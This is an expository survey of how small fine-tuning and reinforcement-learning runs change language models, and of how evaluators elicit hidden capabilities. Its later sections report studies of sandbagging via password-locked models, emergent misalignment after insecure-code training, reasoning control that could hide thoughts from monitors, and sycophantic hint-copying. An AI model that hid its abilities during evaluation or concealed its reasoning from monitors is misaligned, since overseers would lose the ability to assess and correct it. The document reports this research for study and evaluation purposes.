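The claim about information holds up much better, and Raghavendra and colleagues' results don't contradict it. If each of GSM8K's 7,500 training solutions takes 200 bits, the whole set takes less than 200 kilobytes. The steady improvement that Raghavendra and colleagues count against the hypothesis would then support it under the new definition. The two groups disagree mainly about whether "superficial" should mean "only a matter of style" or "needing little added information".

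For someone who has only a base model's samples, the surviving version of the hypothesis is mostly a warning about how to collect them. If half a kilobyte of prompt and code can raise a model's score from under 30% to over 70%, its score without a prompt is a very poor guide to what light training could achieve. Samples drawn with a few good examples in the prompt better predict the format and tone that SFT will produce. They are less informative about reasoning, which can keep improving for thousands of training examples after the format is right.

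## What fine-tuning on very little data changes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat a small dataset and a small adapter as two kinds of short program, but in practice a training run often has one without the other. A run can repeat a single example for thousands of steps and change every weight in the model, or go through thousands of examples and change only 13 numbers. How much the model's behaviour changes depends more on whether the examples affect how it reasons, which facts it gives or what sort of character it plays than on either count.

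### A thousand worked solutions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with long, carefully checked solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 questions, mostly mathematical, with solutions written by Google's Gemini.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 16.5% → 57.1% | 79.4% → 94.8% |
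| s1 | 1,000 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 84.0% → 92.6% |

The two starting scores on the AIME differ by ten points for the same model and 30 problems. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 samples at temperature 0.7, while Muennighoff and colleagues always took the most probable token, so the size of the gain depends partly on how one measures the starting score.

Both datasets are small because their makers discarded most of the examples they started with. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems, dropped those that a 7B model could solve in a few attempts, and kept only those that much stronger reasoning models usually failed to solve. When they fine-tuned the same model on 100,000 less selective examples, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues got 50.0% with the 1,000 examples they selected from a pool of 59,000, and 36.7% with 1,000 chosen at random from the same pool.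 Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, and the difference from 50.0% could be due to chance.

The examples seem to have taught a way of working more than any particular mathematics. Only 54% of the s1 solutions reached the right answer. In *LIMO*, training on the best-written solutions to a set of 500 problems gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst-written solutions to the same set. The best solutions explained their steps and checked them often. Muennighoff and colleagues also forced some of this behavior in their model by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with "Wait", which helped raise its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

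Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on the AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. It has the same size and architecture as the Qwen2.5 model, but Qwen2.5 saw better mathematical text and code in pretraining. This is good evidence that fine-tuning drew on something the newer model had already learned, though it doesn't show that the newer model would have produced solutions like those in the examples unprompted.

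Muennighoff and colleagues took up to 64 samples per problem from the starting model and scored the most common answer. This score never matched the fine-tuned model's. But a majority vote can miss a correct answer that appears in ten of 64 samples. Pass@64, which counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 samples is correct, would be a better test of whether the starting model could produce the right answer.

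### One problem and two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ran GRPO on a single mathematics problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. With eight attempts per copy, a run of 2,000 steps makes about two million attempts at one problem. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

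| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The problem asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail, and its last step is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The dataset gives a slightly wrong answer, 12.8. Out of 128 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before training, 57.8% ended in 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% in 12.8, so the base model could already do nearly all of the reasoning. If 6.3% of attempts end in 12.8 and are rewarded, about 41% of groups of eight contain at least one rewarded attempt. GRPO would therefore have had something to reinforce in around 52 of the 128 groups in the first step.

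Much of the improvement on other problems came from finishing answers properly. Before training, about 40% of the 1.5B model's MATH500 responses had no final answer in the required box, and a similar share fell into endless repetition. By step 60, 97% had a boxed answer and accuracy had risen from 36.0% to 69.8%. The next 1,800 steps added only 4.2 points. In a separate run, rewarding only the correct format produced about 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain.

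The remaining third is harder to attribute to format. The model solved the training problem almost every time before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. When every attempt succeeds, GRPO's advantages are all zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that a small entropy bonus kept the model trying new approaches, while the reward corrected those that failed. By step 1,860, the model's solution to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, but its solutions to test problems were still readable.

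Wang and colleagues found their first problem by training on all 1,209 and picking the one on which accuracy had varied most, but nearly every other problem they tried also raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points. The exceptions were two problems whose reference answer the model almost never gave, in one case because that answer was wrong. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects improves them more.

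The study's most useful result for forecasting required no training. Wang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt, with a solution the model had written itself. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 22.4% to 37.4%, an increase 84% as large as the one from training on the problem. For the 1.5B model, the increase was 45% as large as the one from training. A different solved example, from Qwen's own evaluation code, slightly lowered both models' averages, so one unhelpful prompt is weak evidence that training will fail.

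### Training only 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, kept the data and shrank the update. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the two strongest directions of W, and the P's are small random matrices. All of these stay fixed, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices throughout the network can share.

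Training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues give its score before training as 76%, but their results for a second, harder training set list the same model at 88.2% before training and 91.8% with 13 trained parameters. The gain on GSM8K is therefore either 15 points or less than four, depending on which baseline is right. The average over six benchmarks, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when GRPO trained all 7.6 billion.

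This small change still took 90,000 attempts, because the GSM8K run used all 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each. SFT on the same problems reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while GRPO reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every token of the example solutions, including details that don't matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded.

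Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same score. Morris and colleagues think that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that the update may mainly teach a style, such as writing longer solutions.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) showed that finding such an update doesn't require gradients. Their program tries a setting of the few trainable numbers, counts how many problems the model solves, and chooses the next setting using a statistical model fitted to the results so far. With up to four trainable parameters, this search matched or beat GRPO across ten models from four families. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it passed GRPO's final accuracy after about 2,000 completions on average, whereas GRPO used 101,000. Both scores are for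 the most probable answer, which the search can optimise directly and GRPO cannot. A search this crude can succeed only if good settings are common close to the original model. It could therefore serve as a low-compute trial of how far light training will move a model, although it requires more than samples from the base model.

### Learning the form before reinforcement learning

If much of the gain comes from format, a base model might need only a few examples of that format as SFT. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned the base model OLMo-2-1B on eight three-line examples with deliberately wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO on GSM8K, the model solved 69.3% of test problems in at most two attempts. The figure was 60.7% when the SFT before GRPO used the dataset's full, correct solutions instead, and 35.0% without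 SFT.

The wrong sums probably didn't help. Eight examples with correct sums led to a lower score, 60.9%, but the gap is most likely due to variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that the base model needed to learn where to put its reasoning and answer, because the checker accepted only one exact layout. Without SFT, GRPO still reached 80.1% when the model had 32 attempts, less than ten points behind the other versions.

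Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned 361 versions on GSM8K solutions with different kinds and amounts of error. Average accuracy before GRPO fell from 43.6% with correct solutions to 13.8% when every example contained an error, but after GRPO it was always around 60%. The correlation between scores before and after GRPO was close to zero, even for pass@32. The worst of these versions finished within two points of the version trained on correct solutions, so there was almost no variation in final scores to predict. The result therefore need not contradict Kang and colleagues, who found pass@64 a very good predictor. The experiment covers only one small model and one easy dataset, so it doesn't show whether errors in the SFT data matter more when problems are hard.

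### Facts the base model half knows

With facts, researchers can ask the base model beforehand. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put simple factual questions to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used ten prompts per question, each with four solved examples, and for each prompt took the most probable answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5. They then sorted the facts into four classes and fine-tuned copies of the model on facts from one class at a time. The last two columns show accuracy on facts that were not in the training data:

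| Class | Base model's answers | Share of facts | After training on MaybeKnown facts | After long training on Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% | 98.4% | 55.8% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% | 69.9% | 36.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | Right only in some samples | 17% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 1.0% | 3.2% |

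The classes predicted well which questions each fine-tuned model could answer. Accuracy on Unknown facts was at most 3.2% for every training set in this comparison. "Unknown" only means that the correct answer did not appear in 170 sampled answers, so the base model could still give it one or two per cent of the time.

The classes also predicted how fast the model learned the training facts themselves. When half of them were Unknown, the model did best on held-out questions after five to ten passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions had got worse. Across all the mixtures, test accuracy in per cent roughly followed

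accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same for Unknown facts. With a half-and-half mixture, learning only the known facts gives about 40.6%, and learning the rest as well brings it down to 36.4%. On kinds of question that were absent from training, both effects were less than half as large.

A developer can act on this forecast by stopping training early or removing the Unknown facts. Keeping only the best-known facts, labelled HighlyKnown, is less effective. Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave an overall accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown ones, mainly because it improved accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts.

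*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same classes and finds similar damage. Ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set by about 13 points, to roughly 80%. Self-distillation, which uses the model's own earlier predictions as a training target, kept accuracy at about 92%.

### How far one surprising fact spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) made a forecast from a single probability, without any samples. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords. In one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on that text also gave vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

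For each text, the researchers replaced one of the eight examples in each training batch with the text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then measured the spread as

S = average over related prompts of P_after(keyword) / P_before(keyword)

where the related prompts ask about the same theme, such as the colours of other things. Out of eight measurements made before training, including the text's length and its overall loss, the best predictor of S was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original sentence. Below about one in 1,000, the keyword usually spread to other prompts, and above that it hardly did. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and both in continued pretraining and in instruction tuning.

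One plausible reason is that training must change the model more to make a rare word likely. Raising a keyword's probability to one half takes an increase in log-odds of 4.6 if it starts at one in 100, and 11.5 if it starts at one in 100,000. Since the same weights produce the answers to related prompts, a larger change is likely to have larger side effects. This also fits the finding of Gekhman and colleagues that the facts a model knows least take the longest to learn and do the most damage.

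S is a ratio, so a high value can look more alarming than it is. A keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 has an S of 100 but would still almost never appear in samples. The spread was also much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs. Sun and colleagues reduced the spread by 50 to 95% while the model still learned the text. One method added explanatory text to make the keyword less surprising, and another discarded the largest weight updates.

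### Narrow training that changes the character

Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that the effects of training can spread much further. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. The model then answered unrelated questions in misaligned ways, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or offering malicious advice. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Of the open models they tried, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most clearly, though much less often than GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini hardly showed it.

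Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code written in reply to the same kind of request did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The code in the second control was just as insecure, so the effect apparently depended on what the reply implied about the assistant's intentions.

Later work traces the effect to something like a character that the model has already learned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found a feature that strongly controlled the misaligned answers. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. *Model Organisms for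 Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and also with a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix.

This resembles the mixture that Wolf and colleagues assumed, in which a badly behaved component has a small weight in the model's distribution. Suppose that each training example is e (about 2.7) times more likely under that component than under the rest of the model. If training worked exactly like Bayes' rule, 14 examples would multiply the component's odds by about 1.2 million. Real fine-tuning is far less efficient, since Betley and colleagues saw a much weaker effect with 500 examples than with 6,000. But the mixture model does explain how training on examples about code can change answers about other subjects.

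The original model's samples contained no misaligned answers, so counting them would not have predicted the outcome here. The planned training data might have been more informative. A forecaster could compare the probability the original model assigns to the responses in that data after a prompt describing an honest assistant with the probability it assigns after a prompt describing a malicious one. If the responses are much more likely after the second prompt, training on them might also strengthen behaviours that the examples don't show.

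### When few examples mean a small change

Training briefly on a few examples usually changes a model little if it already gives them a high probability. Raising one response from probability p to near certainty takes −ln p nats of KL divergence on that prompt. This is 2.8 nats for the sail problem's rewarded answer, which has a probability of 6.3%, and 11.5 nats for a keyword with a probability of one in 100,000. These figures cover only the training prompts. The number of examples does not limit how much the model changes on other prompts, and with enough repetition even one example can affect its answers in every subject.

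A small update, for its part, mostly limits memorisation. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each allow 2²⁰⁸ possible updates. By a standard statistical bound, if the 7,500 training problems are a random sample, then with 95% confidence none of those updates scores more than

√[(208 × ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 7,500)] ≈ 0.10

or ten percentage points, better on the training problems than on new problems of the same kind. A forecaster can therefore trust the training score of a tiny update in a way that would be reckless for full fine-tuning. With only one training problem the bound is far above 100% and says nothing, so the success of Wang and colleagues' runs must come from what the base model had already learned.

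A small update can still change behaviour a lot. The 13 numbers act on matrices throughout the network, and they raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the 2024 AIME from 3.3% to 16.0%.

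## Capability elicitation and its ceilings

If training 13 parameters can raise a model's AIME score nearly fivefold, the score before training is a poor measure of what the model can do. Evaluators try to close the gap between score and ability through elicitation, which means using prompting, sampling or fine-tuning to get a model to show abilities it already has. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so undetected abilities can matter more than detected ones.

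### Lower bounds and budgets

Every test result is a lower bound on a model's ability. A good score shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. When the model scores badly, the evaluator learns only that their method didn't work, and another prompt, a longer time limit or a different fine-tuning run might have done better.

The elicitation ceiling is the best score that any method within a stated budget can reach:

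E(B) = highest score(m) over all methods m that cost at most B

The budget B covers the training examples, the compute and the kinds of method allowed, such as prompts alone or prompts and weight changes. A larger budget can never lower the ceiling. With an unlimited budget, the ceiling would depend very little on the model, because a developer could replace its weights with those of a better one.

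*PostTrainBench* (2026) sets a budget of this kind. An AI agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access, one H100 GPU and ten hours, and has to build its own training pipeline without using the test questions. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, raised a small base model's average over seven benchmarks from 4.5% to 36.5%. The version post-trained by the base model's developer averaged 44.8%. But on a tool-use benchmark where the base model scored 0%, the agent's version scored 93.5% and the developer's scored 84%. The developer's version has to handle every kind of task, while the agent trained for one benchmark at a time. Even full commercial post-training can therefore leave a model below its ceiling on a particular task.

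Measured scores can also be too high. If 20 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors, an evaluator who tests them all on 100 questions and reports the best score will report about 59% on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new questions removes this error. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, so researchers have tested elicitation methods on models in which they had deliberately hidden abilities.

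### Hiding an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The models' score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

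| Task | Problems | SFT on good examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3,837 | One example often recovered most of the ability | Recovered most of it |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | One example often recovered most of the ability | Did worse, because the locked model rarely succeeded |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | A few examples helped, but the score never reached the password level | Recovered most of it |
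| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | Took a few hundred examples | – |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions took more examples because each answer contains little information. A choice between four options carries at most two bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits. A single 300-token solution also carries 600 bits if the model gives each token a probability of one quarter.

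The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, lifted the locked models above Llama's own level, but often left them far below the scores they reached with the password, however many answers they saw. For the faults in code, even training on correct reference explanations fell short, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well. Examples written by the unlocked version of the model closed nearly all of the gap, but an evaluator testing for a hidden ability would not have them.

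Without good examples, the researchers could still reward correct answers. In one method, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. If 1% of the answers are correct, about six of those 64 are correct and the other 58 are wrong answers picked at random. When the researchers locked a model into producing random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

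Counting successes in a locked model's ordinary samples would have predicted the results of reinforcement learning reasonably well, but those of SFT very badly. Reinforcement learning has to start from the weak model's ability, which is what the samples show. SFT on a single worked example can bypass that limit because the stronger behaviour is still in the weights.

Abilities that nobody has hidden on purpose may be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform well with the password, which may have made the good behaviour easier to recover. In a toy task, small models that learned the password from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning, though still few overall.

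### Elicitation against an opponent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five models, two of which used a password to hide abilities, and the other team had to find those two.

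In the first phase, the searchers had 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read their answers and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, they could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct solutions per task from a Claude model. They used only one, hoping this would unlock a hidden ability without teaching an honest model much.

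Training on a single solution restored all of the first model's hidden ability and raised its score above what it achieved with the password. The second model was hiding its ability only on a set of cybersecurity exercises, and the searchers ran out of time to train on them. When the researchers did so after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with 13 from the password, so fine-tuning must have done more than restore the hidden ability.

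Honest models improved too, by ten points on some tests. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. A large gain after one example does not by itself show that the model already had the ability.

The example also had to come from the right task. The first model's ability was hidden on many tasks, and training on one usually unlocked others. Training the second model on other tasks did not improve its performance on the cybersecurity exercises. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that training on one locked task unlocked others, but that training on a task outside the lock did little to unlock them. Training the models to stop refusing requests recovered none of the hidden ability here, although it had worked in earlier studies where the training data was closer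 to the test.

Two recoveries out of two is very little evidence of the method's reliability, since by the same calculation as for zero counts, its failure rate could still be as high as 78%. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for other reasons. Such a model might avoid exploring the behaviour that training would reinforce.

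### Telling elicitation from teaching

The speed of learning may help to separate the two. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure based on a model's loss on each new training example just before it trains on that example. If these losses are L₁ to Lₙ, in bits, and the finished model has an average loss of L_final on new examples, then

excess description length = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − n × L_final

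Suppose a model's loss starts at 2 bits per example and ends at 0.5 after 100 examples. The excess is the loss above that final level, summed over the examples. If nearly all of the fall comes right after the first example, the excess is about 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model already had the ability. If the loss falls steadily, the excess is about 75 bits, which makes it more likely that training taught the model the ability.

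In experiments on several model families, *Bits That Count* found that a few bits from one example could unlock a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained parameters instead of bits. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

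Both measures require some training, so neither can forecast from samples alone. They are more useful for interpreting a short trial run. If the loss drops after a few examples, the developer should expect other people to find the ability just as easily.

### Gains expressed as training compute

Evaluators also want to know how far a model's score could rise. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared methods by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score using a method, and a model of the same family would need training compute C′ to reach that score without the method, the gain is C′/C.

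They estimated gains from published results without running experiments of their own. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that uses tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. Some of the other estimates were:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
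|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT's post-training | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

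The size of the gain depends heavily on the benchmark. If ten times the compute normally adds 5 points to a score, a method that adds 10 points has a gain of 100. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, the same 10-point improvement is a gain of only about 3. InstructGPT's figure is so large mostly because extra pretraining does little to help a base model follow instructions.

These estimates predate reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) puts the gain from early reasoning training at a factor of around 10, with estimates for different models and tests ranging from 1 to 100. It assumes that OpenAI's o1 is GPT-4o with added reasoning training, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a retrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Claude comparison, about half of the gain came from training and half from letting the model think for longer. The models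 showed essentially no improvement on around a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at.

Elicitation methods also improve after a model's release. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that these improvements are equivalent to tripling compute each year. If that applied fully to existing models, a model released today would perform in two years like one trained with nine times the compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, with developers applying protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach the dangerous level.

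### Scores that keep rising with the budget

Evaluators can also raise scores by letting a model work for longer. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study of AI agents, around 8% of the tasks in a cybersecurity suite were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The study also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

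If an agent's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, the evaluator has not reached the ceiling. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a ceiling, at least for that way of running the agent. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code.

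The ceiling is especially hard to see from a base model's samples because an agent can spend its tokens on one long attempt and correct its mistakes along the way. Pass@k only adds more separate attempts, so even a thousand short samples would not include a long attempt of this kind.

Light training can reveal more capability even in models that are already post-trained. METR, an independent evaluator, describes an example from April 2026 in its *Notes*. Its researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples of reasoning written according to instructions. On tasks outside the training examples, the models' average score for controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. This ability could help a model hide its reasoning from a monitor, and a safety test without fine-tuning would have underestimated it by a factor of three.

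### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tried to estimate a capability ceiling directly. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with expert staff, good training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

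In biology, the model's scores rose substantially on many tests, mostly because it was trained to stop refusing and to use a web browser better. The trained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On outside tests, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

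The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT on successful solutions and had the model choose between several possible next steps, but neither added more than four points. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. The model failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. It had already been through extensive reinforcement learning on such general skills, so more training on cybersecurity exercises could improve them little.

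OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. This is much stronger evidence than testing the released model would have given, because that model refused many of the biology questions. But the result is still a lower bound on the model's capability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small, their agents used simple tools, and further pretraining might have supplied missing knowledge.

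### Knowledge that was never in the weights

That last possibility raises the question of how much training it takes to supply knowledge the base model lacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that might contain hazardous biological knowledge. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of the documents and did not noticeably affect the models' other abilities.

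To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the full test, so they excluded questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

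The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the missing subjects, but this did not restore the knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining, including attempts to make models unlearn a subject, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. For password-locked models, one example was often enough to recover the ability. Yet ordinary samples could show no sign of the ability in either the password-locked models or the models that lacked the knowledge.

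These results set a ceiling only for that fine-tuning budget, which was about 17 hours on two GPUs and less than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates how much compute a full recovery through pretraining might take. It removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which made its 1.8-billion-parameter models 7,000 times less efficient at turning pretraining compute into medical ability (a compute-equivalent gain of 1/7,000). The loss of efficiency grew with the scale of pretraining.

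Weaker filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining. After the same training to stop refusals, gpt-oss still performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was pretrained on the full amount.

A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A separate safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. A ceiling measured without a search tool therefore doesn't apply when the model has one.

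## Which behaviours in the samples training will amplify

Elicitation starts with an ability that an evaluator already suspects the model has. Reinforcement learning also changes behaviours that nobody is looking for and that the reward does not score, such as agreeing with the user or solving word problems in code. Many of these behaviours already appear in the base model's samples, so a forecaster wants to know which will become more common.

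### The covariance rule

Soubki and colleagues call this side effect trait hitchhiking. A trait is any scorable property of a response, and it hitchhikes when training changes its average level even though the reward doesn't target it.

Let s(y) be the trait score of response y, for example 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and let T be the average score. A training step multiplies each response's probability by a weight

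ω(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y)

The new average score is therefore the old model's average of ω × s_new. The weights themselves average 1 under the old model, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. Writing s_new as s + Δs and subtracting the old average gives

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × Δs)

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. The covariance, or selection term, is positive when responses that show the trait tend to gain probability. The other term, transmission, measures changes in the score of the same response. It is zero for any trait scored from the text alone, since the same reply is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for traits measured inside the network, because training may change how the network represents them.

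Base samples don't contain the weights, but they are enough for a rough forecast if one assumes that training only reweights responses by a right-or-wrong reward. Every correct response to a prompt then gains by the same factor. If the success rate rises from p to q, the rule becomes

ΔT = (q − p) × (a − b)

where a is the trait's rate among correct responses and b its rate among wrong ones. Suppose a model's success on a prompt rises from 20% to 80%, and that half of its correct responses and a tenth of its wrong ones agree with the user. The rate of agreement then rises from 18% to 42%. Under this assumption it could never exceed 50%, its rate among correct responses.

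The forecaster has to compare responses to the same prompt. Training doesn't change how often each prompt comes up, so the weights average 1 on every prompt separately. Suppose a model uses bullet points in all its answers to easy questions and in none of its answers to hard ones. Bullet points will correlate strongly with success across the whole sample, but the selection term is zero because answers to the same question never differ in whether they use bullet points.

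The change in a trait's rate is also zero if no response shows the trait, however well training would have rewarded it. A language model gives every response some probability, so in practice this limit applies to traits that training never samples. For a yes/no trait with rate T, each step adds T × (w − 1) to the rate, where w is the average weight of the responses that show the trait. At a rate of one in a million, a step that doubles the rate adds only another one in a million, but nineteen doublings in a row would take it past 50%. A trait that is too rare for the forecaster to see can still come to appear in most responses over a long run, if the run samples it early enough and keeps rewarding it.

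### Copying the user's hint

The earlier sycophancy experiment, in which a small Qwen model learned to copy a user's suggested answers, is a good test of this reasoning. Each question had four options, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Copying the user's suggestions does better than guessing when they are right half the time, equally well when they are right a quarter of the time, and worse when they are right a tenth of the time.

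The results followed the same order. Copying became dominant when the training hints were right at least half the time, even though the test hints used different wording. With hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints in training, changing the hint had almost no effect on the final model's answers. A forecaster could have estimated the direction beforehand by checking whether the starting model's answers were right more often when they matched the hint. The comparison with guessing wouldn't work for a model that can do the arithmetic. If its own answers were right 60% of the time, copying a hint that was right half the time would lower its reward.

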